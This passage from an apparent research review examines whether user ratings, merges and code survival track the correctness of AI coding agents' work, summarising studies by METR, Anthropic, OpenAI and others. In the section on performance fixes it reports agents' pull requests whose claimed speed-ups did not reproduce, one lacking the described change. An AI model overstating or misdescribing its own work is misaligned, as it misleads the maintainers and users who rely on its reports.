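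Users of GPT-5 sent 32% fewer messages, and there were 16% fewer code pushes. Fewer messages alone could mean that the agent finished sooner, but Chen and colleagues interpret the two drops together as a sign that people gave up more often, which seems likely. The low ratings may thus reflect a real problem that the benchmarks didn't measure, such as the agent being hard to work with even though it solves well-described tasks.

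Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of correctness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on real issues from open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but METR reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. So when ratings and benchmarks disagree, users may be wrong about the code, or they may have noticed something the tests don't cover. The models in the PULSE comparisons are also all several generations old, and current models may produce a different mix of errors.

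### Predicting which code survives

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used OpenHands sessions to train a critic, a model that predicts from the record of an agent's work whether the agent succeeded. They tried two definitions of success in real projects.

The first was whether the project merged the pull request. The second was code survival, which they calculated for each segment of a session, meaning the work between a user's request and the agent's announcement that it has finished:

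survival = the segment's lines in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified

If a segment led to two commits of 80 and 20 lines, and the merged change contains 60 lines of the first and none of the second, survival is 60/100 = 0.6. Merge results are less detailed, since every segment that contributed to an accepted pull request counts as a success, even if somebody later removed its code. But survival is harder to measure, because the researchers have to trace each commit to the segment that produced it. They could do so for only 4% of about 152,000 segments, and had merge results for 6%.

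They measured the critics by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen successful segment a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A critic that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| How the critic was trained | AUC for merges | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| On benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
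| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and behavioural labels | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The behavioural labels cover 24 features of a session, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood requests and user frustration. An AI model labelled every segment, so the critic could also learn from segments with no known outcome.

A critic trained only on benchmarks predicted real outcomes no better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests differs from producing code that people accept. That's plausible, but the critic also did poorly on benchmarks. When choosing the best of eight attempts at a benchmark task, it picked a successful one 46% of the time, while a random choice would have succeeded 58% of the time. Its failure on real sessions may be due as much to the critic's own weakness as to how users judge code.

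The paper also reports that survival is a better training signal than merging, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.58, but this advantage is less secure than it looks. Each critic predicted its own target, so the two numbers partly reflect which target is easier to predict. Without the behavioural labels, the gap almost disappears (0.65 against 0.64). The 0.69 is also the best result from three ways of training on survival with those labels, and the other two scored 0.54 and 0.51.

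A more relevant test of correctness is whether critics trained on user outcomes can recognise code that passes tests. Without the behavioural labels, the critic trained on survival picked a successful attempt 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the one trained on merges and 58% for a random choice. In a separate test, a model fine-tuned on code that had survived in full solved 50.4% of benchmark tasks, compared with 46.2% for one fine-tuned on randomly chosen sessions. Both results suggest kept code is somewhat more likely to be correct, but neither is strong evidence, because the first test used 148 tasks and the second found a difference of 21 tasks out of 500.

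Complaints are also fairly loosely related to whether code is kept. When a user asked the agent to remove or revert its work, the chance that the code counted as surviving fell by only 13 percentage points, although one would expect such a request to almost always lead to removal. The agent may have reverted only a small part, or the AI model may have misread some of the messages. Failures such as incomplete work and insufficient testing lowered the chance of success on benchmarks by 15 to 21 points, but had smaller and less consistent effects on whether code was merged or survived. Either these real outcomes are noisier than benchmark results, or users and reviewers accept much work that a thorough test would reject.

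Wang and colleagues treat survival as a useful signal for training rather than a measure of correctness. Programmers sometimes delete correct code because they have changed their minds. And if the online shop had merged the discount fix, including its refund bug, every line would have counted as surviving.

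## Whether accepted code turns out to be correct

Maintainers are better placed than most users to judge an agent's pull request because they know the project, can read the changed lines and run the tests, and will have to maintain the code they merge. Approval is therefore most likely to track correctness when a maintainer decides whether to merge. Some researchers already treat merges as a sign of success, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained critics on OpenHands sessions.

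The evidence suggests that accepted code can be correct but often isn't. When researchers paid maintainers to review code carefully, the maintainers rejected much of what had passed the tests, partly because of real bugs. In ordinary projects, many merges take minutes and show no sign of review, and a sizeable share of the merged fixes that researchers re-ran didn't work as described. Yet agents' merged code doesn't seem generally worse than people's, at least in the first few months.

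### What maintainers catch that tests miss

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, about 90% of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from.

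They would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore reports the agents' results relative to that figure:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches the maintainers would merge / 0.68

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the passing patches. The unadjusted figures imply that they would have merged a little over a third.

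If maintainers approve 68% of correct patches, the correctness sensitivity of a single review can't exceed 0.68, even if they refuse every wrong patch. But a refusal here meant a request for changes, which in a real project usually leads to a revision. The maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections were probably small.

The maintainers refused some of the agents' patches because the patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, although METR had told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based check. Many participants in the gym experiment missed errors because they didn't think of the right test. The maintainers refused other patches for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Most users can't judge maintainability, but a maintainer can, at least in part, by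 reading the code.

A maintainer's rejection of a patch becomes harder to interpret as agents improve. Claude Opus 4 produced barely more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had only quality problems, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. A developer who took every rejection as a sign of broken code would have missed that progress.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. This seems to have mattered little here. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

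The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old, and each model had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. METR also encouraged careful review by paying maintainers by the hour and adding a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, so the experiment is better evidence of what maintainers can notice than of what they usually notice.

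### Why a faster program is hard to recognise

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined performance fixes in ordinary projects, which are meant to make a program faster or use less memory or other resources. They started from 71,677 pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of agents' contributions to GitHub. A text filter, several language models and finally three of the researchers narrowed these to 1,262 fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. By October 2025, when the data end, projects had closed 1,105 of the fixes, 57% of them by merging.

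A crash is obvious the first time it happens, but to tell whether a program has become faster, someone has to run the old and new versions several times on the same realistic workload, because timings vary between runs. A performance fix that doesn't make the program faster can still pass every ordinary test, so the failure goes unnoticed unless someone measures the speed.

Whether a change makes code faster can also depend on the amount of data. In one Java library, an agent replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new version was 9% slower with the four entries in the pull request's own test, but 4.8 times faster with 600 entries. A maintainer who tried only the small case could have rejected a change that speeds up larger searches.

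The agents' tests were little help. Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and some of those tests were too lenient to be useful. One required an operation to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so code 2,000 times slower would still have passed.

### Running the merged and rejected fixes again

Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes at three workload sizes, with 12 runs of each version at each size. They counted a fix as effective if it reduced typical resource use by at least 5% on the largest workload and the difference was statistically reliable. If the pull request specified a particular speed-up, the confidence interval also had to reach that figure.

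Eighteen fixes sped up the program as much as promised, three sped it up by less, and nine made no significant improvement or slowed it down. In 17 of the 28 cases where the pull request's own tests ran on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the fix was needed.

The researchers also generated more tests for the changed lines and compared the old and new versions. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways the pull request's description didn't mention, on inputs its tests didn't cover. Ten of these failed or gave a different result on inputs within the function's intended use. The binary search, for instance, missed an entry if the user had added entries in descending order. Another fix changed a rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, so that it let a blocked client through once more than 1,024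 clients were active.

A maintainer could measure the speed-up correctly and still miss errors like these. As with the refund bug in the online shop, the request was about one property of the program, but the errors damaged another.

The researchers also tried to re-run 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and 23 of them ran. Here a numerical claim counted as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one:

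r(measured) − 1 ≥ ½ · (r(claimed) − 1)

In this formula, r is the old version's running time divided by the new version's. If an agent claimed to make something twice as fast, the new version had to be at least 1.5 times as fast. Six claims held, four held partly and 13 failed. Of the 13 failed fixes, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change described.

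Qi and colleagues chose the merged and rejected fixes differently and judged them by different rules. The difference between 18 of 30 merged fixes and 6 of 23 rejected ones therefore can't be used to calculate correctness sensitivity or to conclude that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. The researchers picked merged fixes that changed a test and were easy to run in isolation, and rejected fixes that reported a measurement. The rejected fixes got only three runs per version, and for 16 of them, an AI agent supplied the workload because the pull request didn't.

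The merged fixes alone show that approval doesn't guarantee a significant gain. But the 30% of fixes without one isn't an estimate for all merged fixes, because small, self-contained changes were easiest to re-run, and their gains also disappear most easily inside a larger program.

### How little checking a merge may involve

This is partly because maintainers rarely discuss whether a fix works. Nobody gave a reason in 61% of the rejections, and someone asked for a measurement in only 3%.

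With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request comes from the account of the person running the agent, who usually merges it as well. These users merged 209 of their own fixes within an hour, about a third of all merged fixes, and nearly always without a written comment. Some may have read the code before opening the pull request, which GitHub doesn't record, but at least one missed a bug. The owner of an audio library merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store calculated frequencies for reuse, but it never set a value the program needed to recognise audio it had already processed, so the program kept recalculating everything for decoded audio.

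Maintainers can sometimes judge a claim without measuring it, because they know how people use the software. Copilot proposed postponing some slow loading until a program received its first INIT command, and reported that start-up time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to do the loading. The measurement may well have been accurate, but the fix was useless, and no test in the pull request would have shown that.

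### What predicts a merge

Qi and colleagues found no sign that evidence about a fix predicted whether projects merged it, although one would expect it to if merging depended mainly on whether the fix worked. Projects merged 51% of fixes with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those with no test, a difference that could easily be chance. The kind of inefficiency a fix addressed made no detectable difference either.

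The repository's history was a much better predictor of acceptance. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Acceptance also rose with the agent's record in the project, from 37% if the project had never dealt with the agent to 70% if it had merged at least 20 of the agent's pull requests.

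This could be sensible, since a project that has had good experiences with an agent has reason to expect good work from it. The agent's past correctness would then influence the decision, even if nobody checked the latest fix. But the approval would be little evidence of whether that fix is correct, which a developer needs to know to train on the approval.

One incident comes close to a controlled comparison because the same change, with the same merits, was proposed twice. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated some results. The request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved this version within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

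In five repositories with many pull requests from both agents and people, someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Of the approved requests, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged. Without such approval, 12% of the agents' requests and 61% of the people's were merged, a gap that arose mostly because human authors could merge their own work. Merge rates therefore depend on who has permission to merge as well as on the code.

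The code still mattered in one respect. Qi and colleagues calculated how much of each fix consisted of deletions:

deleted-line share = lines deleted / (lines added + lines deleted)

It averaged 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones, and the difference persisted within each of the three largest agents and within repositories. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that rewrite existing code to fixes that add new mechanisms. Claude Opus also compared 40 pairs of fixes without being told the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Opus preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because that fix was simpler or came with more modest claims.

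So decisions aren't just habit, though the model may have seen some outcomes in its training data, and some merged fixes may have improved during review. Rewarding simplicity is also reasonable, because simple code is easier to maintain. But the judge only read the fixes, so its agreement with maintainers isn't evidence that the merged ones worked better.

### Reverts and bugs after the merge

If many wrong changes get through, some of them should cause trouble later. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, 37,623 in all, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The human requests came from repositories that also received agents' requests. The merge rates below follow from the counts in the paper:

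| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from humans by more than chance would explain. The agent with the highest merge rate also had the fewest reverts, and the two with the lowest merge rates had the most. This is roughly what one would expect if projects approved better code more often, at least in comparisons between agents.

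It's weak support, though. There are only five agents, and people may give them different tasks. Users who merge their own Codex pull requests may also be slower to revert them. The revert count is approximate, because Kraishan looked for commits with revert-style messages that touched the pull request's most-changed file. Some of these may have undone a different change to that file, and the count misses rewrites that weren't labeled as reverts.

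Kraishan also measured churn, meaning how much further work a file needed:

churn = 100 · (follow-up commits to the most-changed file / lines changed in the pull request)

Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But most of this advantage seems to come from dividing follow-up commits by the size of the pull request. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, while a person's changed 52, so three follow-up commits would give a churn of about 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for a person. Claude Code's raw number of follow-up commits was only negligibly lower than people's.

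*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) measures errors more directly. It compares how often merged pull requests introduced bugs in Python projects, using 2,275 requests by agents and the same number by people. The agents' requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison can include only bugs that someone has since found.

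These results are reassuring about the code that projects accept, but they are less informative about how well maintainers judge correctness. Accepted code could have few bugs because strict maintainers reject weak agents' mistakes, or because the agents are good enough that maintainers could approve everything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would also have to find out how often the rejected changes were wrong.

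### Why two studies disagree about security

Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns associated with security problems, such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's (odds ratio 0.63). In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged, however, vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many vulnerabilities per line as human-only commits.

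The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different kinds of work. The high rate in the session logs applies only to vibe coding, not to sessions where people and agents wrote code together. The pull requests Kraishan studied came from projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. Some may have been vibe-coded, but many had to satisfy a reviewer, and the study doesn't separate the two.

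The mix of agents also matters. In Kraishan's security analysis, Codex wrote about 59% of the agents' requests, and only 2.5% of its requests matched a pattern. The figure for Claude Code, which most of Baumann and colleagues' sessions used, was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. The studies therefore partly agree about Claude Code, though its requests were also much larger and so had more lines in which a pattern could appear.

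They also counted different things. Kraishan's main comparison is the share of requests with any match, so a request with ten problems counts the same as a request with one. The differences between agents and people were negligible when measured per line. Kraishan's search covered eight types of weakness in three programming languages and did not include the automated-build rule that produced many of the matches in the session logs. Neither method confirms that an attacker could exploit what it finds.

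Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that agents write more or less secure code than people. They are compatible with the idea that code is less secure when nobody reads it, but neither tests this directly.

### How measurement changes the survival of merged code

Some researchers use the survival of merged code as a sign of quality, and they have reached opposite conclusions about agents. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much of this disagreement can come from the way survival is measured. They followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories, and repeated the analysis with different measurement choices.

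Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely an agent's line and a person's line are to be changed at any given time after the merge. If 10 in 1,000 surviving human lines change in a week and the ratio is 0.9, then 9 in 1,000 surviving agent lines change that week. For Devin, the results include:

| What the comparison counts | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
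| Each line, including copied and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Each line, without those files | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request equally, without those files | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of added lines, without those files | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line, without those files, for requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

Devin's code appears to last much longer than people's code if the comparison includes copied and generated lines, but to need changing much sooner if it excludes them. Programs often replace generated files as a whole, which changes thousands of lines without anyone reconsidering them. About 96% of the copied and generated lines were in human pull requests, most of them in a single file, so including them made people's code look shorter-lived than Devin's.

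Devin's code looks worse in the last row because the selection of pull requests changed, not because problems emerged after a longer wait. Requiring eight months of follow-up removed a third of Devin's requests, including one that had added 36,537 lines, or 42% of all its code. Hardly any of those lines had changed, so leaving them out made the rest look much worse. When Rahman and colleagues followed the remaining requests for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, practically the same as in the last row.

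Many of these differences are also less certain than they seem from the number of lines. A single commit can change hundreds of lines in one repository, so the lines aren't independent evidence. Treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals for Devin about 50 times too narrow. With a more suitable method, 40 of 44 versions of the analysis found no significant difference between Devin's code and people's. For the other agents, mostly Copilot, 24 of 44 versions found that the code lasted longer than people's, and only one found the opposite.

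Rahman and colleagues also applied Kraishan's churn measure to their own data. Once they accounted for differences between repositories, no agent's churn differed significantly from people's. This is another reason not to rank agents by churn, though it doesn't test Kraishan's results on reverts or security.

Language models classified the commits behind the later changes and found that only about a quarter fixed defects, with similar shares for agents' and people's code. The rest added features, improved working code or had other purposes.

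### Costs that build up across a project

Some problems may not come from any single merge. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects after they began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each project's adoption by when Cursor's configuration files appeared, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched the projects with 1,380 similar ones that showed no sign of using it.

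The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

effect = change in projects that adopted Cursor − change in comparable projects over the same period

If warnings rose by 50 in the first group and 20 in the second, the estimate would be 30. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed similarly without Cursor. A team that adopted Cursor at the start of a big push to write new features would break that assumption, even after careful matching.

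In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity rose by 41%, and both stayed higher. Further analysis suggested that these increases slowed later development. More code naturally brings more warnings and complexity, but complexity rose even when He and colleagues allowed for the pace of development.

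This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that agents' merged pull requests introduce no more bugs than people's. Suppose a project gets five warnings for every 1,000 lines of code, whether a person or an agent writes it. If an agent raises the monthly output from 1,000 lines to 4,000, the project gets 20 new warnings a month instead of five, even though no individual change is worse. The number of people who have to deal with those warnings may not have grown.

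Agents have improved a great deal since these projects adopted Cursor, so the size of the effect may be different now. The delay would still distort feedback, because a user asked for a rating in the first month would probably report, correctly, that work was going much faster. When the project later slowed down, there might be no single merge to blame, since a maintainer could have had good reason to approve every one.

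## Whether users can tell that one agent is better or worse than another

A user can check finished work against what she asked for. To judge how good the agent is, she would also have to know what another agent would have produced, or how well she would have done alone. If an agent takes 40 minutes to fix a discount bug in an online shop, she doesn't see that a better agent would have taken 10, or that she could have fixed it herself in 30.

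Individual users seem to be bad at telling whether one agent is better than another, even when the difference is fairly large, though the evidence comes from a few small experiments. Large groups of users do better. At least twice in 2025 and 2026, users complained that an AI product had become worse, and its developer later confirmed it.

### Why a single user learns so little

The effect of choosing agent A over agent B for a task is

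effect = result with A − result with B

and normally only one of these results ever exists. Users end up comparing A's work on Monday's task with B's work on Tuesday's, and the tasks may differ more than the agents do.

Suppose agent A gets 90% of tasks right and agent B gets 80%, and a programmer gives 20 tasks to each. Even if she recognises every error, there is a 25% chance that B will seem to do at least as well as A. If she notices only half of the errors, the chance rises to 39%.

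A developer can pool many users' reactions. If users notice half of the errors and approve everything else, they approve 95% of A's work and 90% of B's. With 10,000 ratings of each agent, the margin of error on that five-point difference is only about 0.7 points. Pooled feedback can therefore distinguish two agents that hardly any single user could tell apart, as star ratings on the OpenHands platform did with two Claude models. But pooling reduces only random error. If people give the better agent harder tasks, or expect more from it, collecting more ratings won't correct the resulting bias.

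There may also be no single best agent software, because the best choice may depend on the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a benchmark study from September 2026, ran the same models inside different agent software. OpenCode scored highest with one model, and a rival called pi scored highest with another. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact and treat it as something to test.

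### Developers who felt faster but were slower

The best-known evidence that users misjudge AI tools is a randomised trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

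Before doing the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%. But even if AI slowed the developers by only 2%, their estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points. They were also comparing working with AI to working without it, which should be easier than comparing two agents.

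People may partly judge speed by effort. In the experiment that compared Copilot with OpenHands, the agent halved the time users spent working but didn't finish the tasks sooner, which could easily feel faster to users. Agents may also make more work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but that code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A programmer could correctly judge that her own work goes faster but overestimate how much sooner her team will finish.

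The trial's tools are now many generations old, so we can't assume the slowdown applies to current agents. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

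METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

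The follow-up therefore can't show whether developers have become better judges. Their reluctance to work without AI might reflect good judgement. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. If those figures are right, that developer could tell the difference very well.

In November 2026, METR tried a design in which participants couldn't choose their tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and the figure describes performance rather than users' opinions. The same design could test users'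 judgement directly if participants didn't know which model they had and were asked to guess.

### How much people say AI helps them

Between February and April 2026, METR also asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

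Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

Surveys have tended to give larger estimates than field experiments. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, also found more positive results in studies of perceived productivity than in studies with objective measures. But such comparisons usually involve different people, tools and definitions of productivity. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had measured both the perceived and the actual effect for the same people in the same terms, its own trial with 16 developers. That is a narrow basis for saying that programmers in general can't tell how much AI helps them.

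Users can perceive some differences. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had worked with both a coding agent and a chatbot said that the agent was more helpful and easier to use, but that they understood the code less well when using it. They still preferred the agent, so a company that looked only at their preference would not have learned about the loss of understanding.

### Employees with a weaker negotiator

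Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares two agents more directly. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might like to buy. Agents then negotiated for them on Slack without human involvement.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know what distinguished the runs.

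In the mixed runs, employees completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price of an item was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Afterwards, the employees reviewed and ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher (p = 0.345). They also rated individual deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

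This conclusion is less certain than the difference in prices. With only 28 people, the share who would prefer the Opus run could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 76%. If the true share were 70%, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant preference only about half the time. The fairness ratings are also an imperfect measure, since both $38 and $65 could be fair prices for a broken bike. The employees had reasons other than price to like or dislike a run, because the agents chose what to buy, and one agent bought its user a snowboard that he already owned.

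On the other hand, the employees had much better information than ordinary users would, because they could see what four sets of agents had achieved with the same belongings. They still showed no clear preference. Someone who sells a bike through one agent sees only the $38. That price is an observable outcome, but the seller can't tell whether it is a good one without knowing whether another agent could have gotten a better offer.

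### Replays and an accidental experiment

If users can't tell which agent is better because they have no comparison, showing them one should change their opinions. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried this with recorded coding sessions in *SWE-WhatIf*. Their software infers from each recording what the user wanted, what the user would accept and what led to each request. A simulated user then works through the same task with a different agent and objects only to things the real user would have objected to.

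Sixteen people supplied their own sessions and read replays of them with three agents. Afterward, fourteen changed their ranking of the agents, and ten changed their first choice. Some said they had learned when a cheaper model was good enough.

Their original rankings were evidently not very firm, but the new ones aren't necessarily more accurate. In about half of the replays in a separate test of the simulator, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. When Kim and colleagues used replays to rank five models, the best model depended on how users worked, such as whether they gave all the details at the start. A user's preference could therefore be right for her own work even if it doesn't hold for users in general.

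A US export-control order created an accidental experiment by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. Claude Code users who had relied on that model had to use an older one, usually Opus 4.8. The rate at which their work was merged barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard.

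The developers may still have noticed. They may have put in more effort or postponed difficult tasks, and either model may have been good enough for most of their work. But a company that relied on merges to compare the two models would have learned little from the switch.

### Declines that users noticed

Users can more easily tell when an agent they already know gets worse, because they remember how it handled similar tasks in the same project. In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs.

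Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives dates for two of the bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. The other affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 9 September, 35 days after the first bug began, Anthropic confirmed that it had found real faults and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them.

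The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the first bug affected only 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, even in the worst hour. Most users could therefore have had a normal session while others were complaining, which made single reports hard to interpret.

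On 9 September, Anthropic was still looking into complaints about another model, Claude Opus 4.1. Three days later, it announced that it had found the root causes of the reported problems. Some complaints may still have had causes other than the three bugs.

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code for several weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which appeared on 23 April, attributes the decline to three separate changes:

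| Change | Introduced | Undone | Days | What internal checks found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly weaker results, much less waiting |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | No problem |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No decline |

The bug is the best example of users noticing something the developer had missed. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost track of why it had done things. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and strange tool choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made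 the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact version the public uses. Part of the value of user feedback here came from the variety of users' situations rather than from any special skill at judging code.

For the shorter messages, a broader set of tests eventually showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. An individual user probably couldn't have detected a drop that small, though the effect on some kinds of work may have been larger.

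The reduced reasoning is less clear evidence that users can tell when an agent gets worse. Anthropic had explained the trade-off in a message inside the product, which may have influenced people who felt that the agent had become less intelligent. Most users also kept the new setting, even after Anthropic made it easier to see that they could change it, so the people whose complaints led the company to reverse its decision may not have been typical.

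### Complaints without a known cause

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent had a less definite result. Complaints that Codex had got worse increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics showed an immediate sign of a problem. The company assigned a team to test possible explanations full time for a week, moved all staff to the public version of Codex and collected more detailed reports from users.

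On 31 October, OpenAI reported that it had found several small causes rather than one large one. A bug in how the software chose words made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse in tests. An analysis of whether users came back from hour to hour gave some support to this result, so OpenAI removed the hardware. Users' pooled behaviour seems to have reflected a difference that individual users probably couldn't have identified.

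Another cause was partly how people used the agent. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of summaries grows. Codex was doing this in more sessions than before. Users with longer conversations would have been right that their results were getting worse, even if the agent had not changed.

Users also complained that tasks took longer, although response times had improved overall. OpenAI found a few sessions in which the agent had repeated a task with longer and longer time limits. Those users were right that their tasks took longer, but the average response time didn't show it.

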